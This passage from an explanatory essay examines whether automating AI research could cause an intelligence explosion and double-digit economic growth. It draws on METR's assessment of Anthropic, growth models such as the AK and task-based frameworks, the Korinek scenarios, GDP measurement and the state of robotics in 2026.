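The finding that compute and labour are substitutes is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, their baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but in their model an estimate below 1 means that compute and labour are complements. However, 0.89 is too close to 1 to be distinguished from it.

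### Letting the supply of chips grow

The most demanding version of the forecast is an explosion on existing chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, 2026) lets hardware and the wider economy grow too. In this model, better AI raises output, the extra income pays for more chips, and more chips make AI better.

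Their condition covers all these loops at once. It depends on how much a 1% rise in each technology or input speeds up additions to itself and to each of the others. Suppose that a 1% rise in software speeds up additions to software by 0.7% and additions to the chip stock by 0.4%, and that a 1% rise in chips speeds up additions to chips by 0.7% and additions to software by 0.4%. Neither software nor chips could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both rise by 1%, additions to each rise by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, and the whole system accelerates. For larger systems, the test is whether the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers exceeds 1.

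One of their simulations reaches a singularity, where the model's growth becomes infinite, within six years. This requires the combined feedback to stay above 1 however advanced the technology becomes, so no input can become a bottleneck as the others grow. Income must also be spent on hardware. In the version of the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, chips and data accumulate one-for-one with output. But chip factories and grid connections take years to build, so a feedback loop that depends on hardware would be slow at first.

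However, the loop doesn't depend on the whole economy growing first. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI company can spend its own growing revenue on chips, as companies already do. The scarcity of chips is therefore a better argument against an explosion within months than against one that takes a decade.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether the software loop can already sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three numbers:

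(*λ*/*β*) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points gained per unit rise in ln *A*)

The loop sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1. With *λ*/*β* estimated at 1 and the last factor at about 6.5, each index point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that condition.

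The gain so far seems to have been smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not yet found a clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have produced more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

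This result could easily change. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, but one estimate they cite is tenfold. Using that estimate raises *λ*/*β* to ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would exceed it. Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less than they assume.

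OpenAI's figure also shows a tradeoff that human researchers don't create. Automated researchers and their experiments both need chips, so a lab with a fixed supply has to take compute from one to give it to the other.

### Other places where the loop could stall

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The companies' researchers have more direct experience of recent progress but also more to gain from optimism, so the split doesn't show who is right. The sample also wasn't random, since 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part.

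Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hardest part was telling good ideas from bad ones. A lab that could generate many proposals but not rank them would waste scarce compute on poor experiments.

Progress could also stall because AI improves only part of the software. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them so efficient that it needs almost none. The run still needs the other half, so overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such short-lived gains "growth spurts". They expect the fastest gains where checking a result takes few resources, but some of those gains are limited. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast.

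Some improvements also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, in pretraining, algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm adds nothing until a lab has enough compute to use it. Defenders can answer that developers looked for methods suited to large scale because compute kept growing, and that if it stopped growing, they would look for methods suited to the chips they had.

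### What METR measured at Anthropic

Models of this kind need evidence from inside the labs, and the most detailed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

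This estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

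The unreleased models matter because, as Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster of AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that criticism but said that publishing the causes could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

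METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in progress, which counts against the view that only more hardware can speed up progress. But this finding doesn't test whether progress could explode on existing chips, because the industry was adding chips throughout. METR also saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would halt progress within a year, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff changed their minds about bottlenecks several times and have little confidence in this conclusion.

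A doubled pace also does not show that the loop sustains itself. In the idea production equation, a single jump in *S* raises the growth rate at once, but if *β* is above zero, the gain fades as ideas become harder to find. A lasting acceleration requires *S* to keep rising fast enough to more than offset the effect of *β*.

### Faster researchers and slower labs

Individual researchers report much larger gains than METR found for the company. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that were true and the company's progress only doubled, progress would be proportional to researchers' productivity raised to the power 0.28, since 12^0.28 ≈ 2. Either the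 staff greatly overestimate their gains, or something other than their labour, such as compute, holds the company back. METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

Counts of computer code are more objective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, finds that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled under every standard model he tried, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey published in May (METR 2026), technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

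### Google DeepMind's account

*Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times at the end of November 2026 that self-improvement was behind the recent leap in the abilities of the lab's models. *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (unwire.hk, 2026) notes that the interview gave no figure for the size of the effect. Mathur also reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, so extra compute may explain part of the leap. The interview is weaker evidence than METR's measurements because Kavukcuoglu was explaining his own lab's results and had a commercial interest in its models.

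AI can also help a lab without speeding it up. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more research effort every year just to keep its pace. AI could be supplying much of that effort at Google DeepMind and only be preventing a slowdown.

Companies can also understate how much they are accelerating AI development. METR found that Anthropic did so in its public risk report in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

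### Getting more from each experiment

Choosing experiments well would ease a shortage of compute, and AI's judgment about research seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who compared AI's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who found that AI still had weaknesses in both research taste and execution.

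AI with better judgment could learn more from small experiments, which would weaken the argument about complements. Whitfill and Wu treat *x*, the factor for learning from small experiments, as fixed. If better AI raises *x*, a lab can run more useful experiments on the same number of chips, and a low *σ* no longer stops progress. For example, if AI could learn as much from an experiment half the size, the lab could run twice as many.

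Such gains have a limit, since no choice of experiments can extract more information than the experiments contain. Some ideas may also fail only at full size, which small tests would not reveal. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a lab test directly how far labour can replace compute by randomly giving research teams different amounts of each and comparing their progress. They note that this would be expensive and suggest a cheaper version in which AI agents replace the human researchers.

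Even a strong feedback loop might speed up only some abilities. The index behind METR's estimate measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI research has many such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in software and mathematics than in work where success is harder to judge. AI could then become far better at improving AI with little effect on the rest of the economy.

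## Whether automation can produce double-digit economic growth

In the simplest growth model, cheap machines that can do all the work people now do are enough to produce double-digit growth, even without an intelligence explosion.

### When machines can do every job

An ordinary economy gains less and less from each extra machine, because it runs short of people to work with them. A bakery with one baker and ten ovens has little use for an eleventh. If machines could also do the baker's work, the owner could double output by doubling the number of machines. The same would hold for the whole economy:

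*Y* = *A* × *K*

*Y* is yearly output, *K* is the value of all capital (buildings, machines, chips and robots), and *A* is the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year. (It is unrelated to the *A* for software in the equation of idea production.) If people invest a share *s* of output and a share *δ* of capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate

*g* = *s* × *A* − *δ*

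In what economists call the AK model, the growth rate is the saving rate times the ratio of output to capital, minus depreciation. A rich economy typically saves 25% of its output, produces about a third of the value of its capital each year, and loses 5% of that capital to depreciation. Its growth rate in the model is therefore 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year. Replacing every worker with machines would barely speed up growth if a dollar of the new capital produced no more than a dollar of capital does today.

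For growth of 30%, *A* has to be (0.30 + 0.05) / 0.25 = 1.4. Capital would then produce output equal to its own value in under nine months, compared with three years now. A higher saving rate would lower the required *A*.

| Growth per year | *A* needed with 25% saving | Time for capital to produce its own value | *A* needed with 50% saving | Time for capital to produce its own value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
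| 10% | 0.6 | 20 months | 0.3 | 40 months |
| 15% | 0.8 | 15 months | 0.4 | 30 months |
| 30% | 1.4 | 9 months | 0.7 | 17 months |

Technical progress can raise *A*. An increase from one third to 1.4 is 4.2-fold and would take 144 years at 1% a year, about the normal pace of productivity growth. At 40% a year, the rate at which the computing a dollar buys has grown, it would take just over four years. Most capital, such as buildings, roads and power lines, improves far more slowly than chips, so *A* would grow at a rate between these two in a fully automated economy.

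### Three ways to reach 30%

*A* could also jump because a cheap machine replaces an expensive worker. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate what an AI worker would cost. They take a common guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, which is about what one H100 chip can do. At the hardware prices they used, that much computing cost about $15,000. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

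*s*^(10/7) × $150,000

With a 25% saving rate, the threshold is about $20,700, so the $15,000 worker is cheap enough. The model includes no technical progress and keeps hardware prices constant. Growth is fast because $15,000 of hardware does the job of an average American worker, who produces well over $100,000 a year with the usual equipment.

The result is sensitive to the cost of each worker. If each one needed $100,000 of hardware, perhaps for a robot body, the same formula would give growth of about 10% before depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume very little hardware wears out each year. If AI hardware lasted only five years, growth with the $15,000 worker would be roughly 22%. The weakest assumption is that software will use a chip as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, across all kinds of work.

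Erdil and Besiroglu's other main argument includes new ideas as an input to production. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same designs as the first. Doubling machines, workers and ideas together therefore more than doubles output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to explain why world growth sped up over the last 10,000 years. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because an economy can always build more of them.

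The condition for this loop to accelerate is

*b* + *λ*/*β* > 1

where *b* says how output responds to capital (a 1% rise in capital raises output by *b*%), and *λ*/*β* is the ratio from the equation of idea production. That ratio was about 1 for AI software, but Erdil and Besiroglu take it to be only 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, where new ideas are much harder to find. Growth then accelerates if *b* is above 0.68. With full automation *b* should be close to 1, unless land or minerals run short.

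The Foundation for American Innovation essay objects that the United States already has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that ignore the problem, but Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation already allows for it, because its figure of 0.32 comes from the same line of research on falling productivity in science.

A burst of automation could also produce explosive growth for a while through a level effect, a one-time rise in the level of output. If AI raised output tenfold within nine years, growth would average 29% a year over that period, even if it then fell back to normal.

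Erdil and Besiroglu find that most growth models predict explosive growth once AI can do nearly all work. In one model they mention, which Robin Hanson built in 2001, growth rises from 4.3% to about 40% a year. They also warn that these predictions rely on the models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

### Baumol's effect

Few economists dispute that double-digit growth is mathematically possible. Moll and Imas say that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that a textbook model with innocuous-looking parameter values can produce explosive growth. Critics mainly doubt that machines will take over every task, and they argue that the remaining tasks will limit growth across the whole economy.

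The economist William Baumol noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming is the standard example. A combine harvester does the work of dozens of people, so food is cheap, and rich countries spend a small part of their income on producing it. Doubling farm productivity again would therefore add little to total output. Spending moves towards work whose productivity is hard to raise, such as nursing or teaching, and slow progress there increasingly holds back overall growth.

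Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to automation. They start from an older model by Joseph Zeira, in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. Long-run growth in this model is *g* / (1 − *α*), where *g* is the rate of ordinary technical progress and *α* is the share of tasks that machines do. If *g* is 1.3%, automating a third of tasks gives growth of about 2%, and automating 90% gives 13%. Under this model, growth should have risen throughout the twentieth century as machines took over more work, but in the United States it stayed roughly constant.

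Aghion and colleagues get steady growth by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. The tasks that people still do then limit growth because they are "essential and yet hard to improve". In their main example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth never speeds up, and workers keep earning about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks shrinks towards zero.

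In their equations, if other technology does not improve and capital keeps up, long-run growth equals the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year divided by one minus the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks a year gives 2% growth, so 10% growth would require automating 5% a year.

### The same formula for both sides

A simpler calculation shows why optimists and sceptics can cite the same model. Suppose AI makes a share *a* of tasks *x* times as productive and leaves the others unchanged. The general formula for output, as a multiple of its starting level, is

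*Y* = (*a* × *x*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *a*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If *σ* is 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (*a*/*x* + (1 − *a*))

As *x* grows without limit, *a*/*x* approaches zero and output approaches 1 / (1 − *a*). Perfecting half of all tasks therefore only doubles output, while perfecting 90% of them multiplies it by ten. Over 15 years, these gains amount to annual growth of 4.7% and 16.6%, respectively. This formula could produce both Moll and Imas's baseline and Amodei's forecast, given different guesses about how much work AI will take over.

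In the formula, the same number of people stay at every task, even where machines have made them unnecessary. If AI took over half the tasks and those workers moved to the other half, twice as many people would do each remaining task, and output would double again. The limit would then be 1 / (1 − *a*)².

| Share of tasks improved | Output if *x* = 10 | Output if *x* = 100 | Limit if workers stay put | Growth per year over 15 years | Limit if workers move | Growth per year over 15 years |
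|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.7% | 4 | 9.7% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 16.6% | 100 | 36% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 36% | 10,000 | 85% |

The growth from automation depends heavily on whether displaced workers can move to other jobs. If all of them could do one of the remaining jobs, automating half of all tasks would be almost enough for double-digit growth over 15 years. But many could not switch quickly, since an accountant can't become a nurse or an electrician in a few months. The real figure should therefore lie between the limits where all displaced workers move and where none do.

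The elasticity matters just as much, and nobody has measured it well. The value of 0.5 comes from Anders Humlum's estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from well below 1 to above 1. With an elasticity of 0.2, perfecting 90% of tasks raises output only 1.8-fold if workers stay in their current tasks and 18-fold if they move to the remaining 10%.

### What past automation suggests

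In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) try to settle the question by using historical data to estimate how much of American growth came from automation. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself produces no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving and workers hardly do. On individual tasks, machine productivity has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than worker productivity.

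They then estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. This supports the critics' point that better machines achieve little if they stay confined to the tasks they already do. It also supports the other side, because extending machines to new tasks has been the main source of growth, and AI could extend them to a great many more.

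Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of the whole business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Even the second future is slow by the standards of many AI forecasters, because growth cannot explode until machines have taken over the last weak links.

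This history relies partly on weak data about which tasks machines took over in which year. No official statistics record this, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool. They call the resulting measurement "heroic" and describe their numbers as preliminary.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones, argues that his finding of slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity he assumes (0.2) and hardly at all from the pace of automation (about 2% a year). It adds that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do the weak links too, which is correct, since with *a* = 1 the formula gives *Y* = *x* whatever the elasticity. But this point supports fast growth only if the last tasks are automated soon after the others. In the past they haven't been, because each machine was built for particular jobs and left many others untouched. The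 paper expects AI to be general enough to change this.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces most of the disagreement to weak links. It contrasts the AI companies' expectations with a figure from Jones and Tonetti's paper, that output will be 4% higher by 2040. The historical record doesn't show which view is right, because no past machine could learn almost any intellectual job. But it is a reason to look closely at whatever AI still can't do, which currently includes most physical work.

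### Five assumptions and the replies

Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold for AI to bring double-digit growth soon, and they doubt that all five will.

The case for sustained double-digit growth assumes that automation is fast and covers the whole economy, because a few industries can't lift total growth to 10% on their own for long. The best reply is that growth may jump before automation has gone very far. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in GATE, the model behind the forecast of 30% growth by 2035, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and can exceed 30% a year when it has automated about 50–70%. In the simpler formula, however, perfecting 30% of tasks can at most double output, even if every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks. Growth of 20% a year would use up that gain in about four years, so growth stays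 high only if further automation follows quickly.

*People keep spending heavily on what AI produces.* Moll and Imas think spending could instead shift to messy jobs, services people want from another person, and scarce physical inputs such as land. Growth is roughly the average growth of each product, weighted by its share of spending. If people spend half their money on things AI makes and the other half of the economy grows by 2%, the AI half must grow by 18% for total growth to reach 10%. If AI's products become so cheap that they make up only a fifth of spending, they must grow by 42%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who make such arguments often underestimate an AI that can do almost any job, since it would leave few other products for people to spend more on. This reply is persuasive for legal advice but much less so for land or live concerts.

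The argument for double-digit growth assumes that someone buys the output and that firms invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses the writer Martin Ford's worry that demand could fall because the workers who lose their wages are also the customers. The usual answer is that the owners of the machines can spend or invest the income instead.

*AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.* Attacks would have to be very damaging to prevent double-digit growth. If an economy would otherwise grow by 15%, losing 4% of its output to attacks would still leave growth of about 10% that year. To hold growth down in later years, attacks would have to destroy a rising share of output, because losing the same share every year lowers output but not its growth rate. Fear of attacks could do more harm than the attacks if it stopped companies from handing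 important work to AI.

AI could automate research and make technology advance explosively, but it is uncertain whether scarce compute allows this. Double-digit growth may not depend on such advances. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, cheap AI workers produce growth above 30% with no technical progress.

The five conditions are not independent. If they were, each would need a 72% chance for all five to hold with a probability of 20%, the break-even point in MacAskill's bet. But AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could very probably automate research as well, and firms would be keen to invest in it. If the fifth condition is also unnecessary, multiplying five probabilities gives an answer that is much too low.

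Moll and Imas also suggest why AI insiders might expect too much. People whose own work has changed completely may assume that the rest of the economy is changing just as fast. Others may have a motive to believe it, or may be swayed by elegant mathematics.

The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* tests only part of their claim. They call growth above 10% extremely unlikely for the next 10 to 15 years, but the bet requires growth of 15% and ends in 2033. If the economy grew by 12% in 2032, or by 20% in 2037, Moll would win the bet even though he had been wrong about growth.

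### How Anthropic's model reaches 15%

Charles Jones also helped build the model behind Anthropic's three scenarios. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so the model has weak links. One of its scenarios still ends in double-digit growth.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which cover management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62.4% of workers, and AI can affect their tasks. It affects nothing that the others do, such as building or cleaning. AI raises total factor productivity by roughly

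labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can do × share of those it is used for × gain on each

In the "substantial" scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The 0.6 is labour's initial share of income. The 0.45 is the productivity gain expressed as a logarithm, which means that AI makes a task 57% more productive.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
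| Share of the economy's tasks AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those it is used for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Total factor productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
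| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Growth of output | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Financial Express described the extreme scenario as one in which AI automates nearly all knowledge work. In the paper, AI can do about 80% of cognitive work by 2030 but does just under half of it.

Growth reaches 15% partly because the main inputs multiply one another. Compared with the substantial scenario, AI can do 1.7 times as many tasks, people use it for 1.5 times as large a share of them, and the gain on each is 1.8 times as large. Together, these make the effect on productivity more than four times as large.

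Capital adds as much to growth as productivity does. When AI takes over a task, a machine replaces a worker, so the economy needs more machines. In the extreme scenario, productivity accounts for 7.3 points of growth, and most of the rest comes from the fast-growing stock of capital. The size of the gain depends heavily on how quickly people can build that capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns. If it grows by only 1%, output in 2030 is 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%. A long shortage of chips or grid connections would push output toward the lower figure.

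AI's ability and its use both follow S-shaped curves, and almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. In the extreme scenario, output rises by 40% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10% a year. The 15.4% figure covers only the final twelve months, when the curves are steep. It is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6%, so MacAskill would win his bet in early 2030 on this path.

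Growth this fast could not last if AI were limited to cognitive work. Suppose AI did all cognitive work at no cost, capital were plentiful at today's rate of return, and every displaced worker found another job. Output would then rise to 1 / (1 − 0.624)², or about seven times, its level without AI. Spread over 15 years, that would add almost 14% a year, after which AI would add no further growth. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots, which could raise this limit on output.

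Faster research contributes almost nothing in the extreme scenario, where the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Research receives a fixed share of output in the model, so its budget grows only as fast as the economy, and bigger budgets take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues call the 0.6% figure a likely lower bound because research never improves automation in the model. The assumed gain per task already includes any progress from AI improving itself. The scenario therefore shows that double-digit growth is possible without faster research across the whole economy, but not that it is possible without rapid progress in AI.

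For comparison, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what they expect AI to do and ran the complete responses through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 10%. The median is close to the substantial scenario and slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5%. It is also higher than the 4.7% growth the American economy reached in the fastest year of the dot-com boom.

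The two sides are closer than they appear from their headlines. Most of the gap between 5% and 15% growth depends on how much cognitive work AI does by 2030, how much better it does that work, and how fast capital can grow in response. Statisticians can start to measure all three within a year or two.

### What GDP leaves out

All these forecasts concern gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, adjusted for inflation. GDP is a poor measure of some of the things AI may change most.

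GDP misses much of the benefit of things that cost little. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* points out that the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero even when its benefit is immense. If a family uses a free chatbot to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, recorded spending on legal services falls by $500, even though the family still gets a will and keeps the money. Korinek and colleagues leave such household use out of their scenarios for the same reason.

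Rapid growth in a small industry can also be hard to see. According to the newsletter Import AI, economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada find that the American "AI economy" is growing at 2,000% a year but barely shows up in national statistics. At that rate, output is 21 times as large after a year. If the price per unit falls to a twenty-first of what it was, total spending doesn't change, and real GDP rises only if statisticians correctly record the fall in price.

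This affects the bet, which depends on official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If AI cured diseases and gave everyone an excellent free tutor but measured growth stayed at 5%, MacAskill would lose. Moll and Imas acknowledge that GDP may not capture all of AI's benefits, but a prediction of 15% growth is about measured GDP, so unmeasured benefits don't count towards it.

GDP can also overstate the benefit to most people because it doesn't measure who receives the income. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, output in 2030 is almost a third higher than without AI, but workers' total pay is only 0.5% higher, while owners of capital receive 81% more. Total pay for cognitive work falls by 31% because there are fewer jobs and each pays less, while other workers gain nearly the same amount. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social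 Security and Medicare combined, would offset cognitive workers' losses. The economy in this scenario could easily afford it, but no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

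## Physical work and robots

Anthropic's extreme scenario leaves physical work to people, and about 38% of American workers have physical jobs. If machines can't do these jobs, AI will leave much of the economy untouched, and that part will hold back the rest.

Dettmers goes further and expects robots to have little effect. He argues that real AGI has to be able to do physical tasks and that data from the physical world costs too much to collect. He adds that factories already use specialised machines that work better, and that most of the remaining tasks aren't worth automating.

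### Dettmers's case against robots

Whether AGI must include physical tasks is partly a matter of definition. Dettmers includes them because he thinks physical work makes up the largest sector of the economy. That is doubtful in the United States, where most workers have cognitive jobs. Under generous assumptions, AI that did only cognitive work could still raise American output about sevenfold, so AI could be transformative even if robotics failed.

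His claim about data has better support. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a column on Chinese factories, estimates that training a basic general-purpose robot model takes tens of millions of hours of real-world data, and that only about 500,000 hours exist. But companies can pay to collect more. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 of its Optimus humanoids practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. If 10,000 robots each practised for 5,000 hours a year, they would produce 50 million hours of data annually. At $30,000 each, the robots would cost $300 million, a small fraction of what the industry spends on chips.

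The American company Figure is spending $1 billion to pay people to film themselves doing chores. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports that its robots' success rate at chores rose sixfold within about a month, which means they had been failing at least five times in six. Good data may be harder to buy than large amounts of it. On City News Service's rough scale, simulated data gets a robot to a score of 30 to 60, and practice in training centres to about 80. Only data from working production lines, with their oil stains and changing light, raises the success rate above 98%.

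Specialised machines are better at the jobs they were built for. A fixed robotic arm can load a part in as little as ten seconds, while a skilled worker takes about 15 and a humanoid takes 35 to 40. But most factories are far from fully automated. Western Europe had 267 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, according to That's Technology's *Robots on the Rise* (2026). South Korea, one of the most automated countries, had 1,220, according to Hernández Dalas (2026), in *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR*. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* explains that most car plants were designed for people, and that rebuilding one around ordinary robots often costs more than the robots.

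If specialised machines do physical work best, AI could still transform that work by designing and programming more of them, and the clumsiness of humanoid robots would matter less.

To argue that some physical tasks aren't worth automating, Dettmers says he can unload his dishwasher in two minutes. If he does it daily, that takes about 12 hours a year, worth $365 at $30 an hour, which is too little to justify buying a $30,000 robot. But a general-purpose robot would do many jobs. If it replaced one full-time worker at the same wage, it would save about $60,000 a year. Dettmers is right about many single tasks, but not about building, farming and cleaning, which employers spend a great deal on.

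### Robots in 2026

Factories worldwide use five million industrial robots and installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). Humanoids are still rare. Counts for 2025 range from about 7,000, which excludes consumer and military robots (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*), to an estimated 16,000 (Denain and Rivière, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch AI, 2026). Omdia counts 13,000 (TechNode, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026). Manufacturers also disagree about what to count. The Chinese company Unitree objects that its rival AgiBot includes robots on wheels (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026).

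Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. AgiBot says it had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. Tesla is well behind its promises. Musk said it would build 10,000 robots in 2025, but by January 2026 he reported only several hundred, according to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027*. Tesla started a high-volume production line in October but has not published a price or the number built, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

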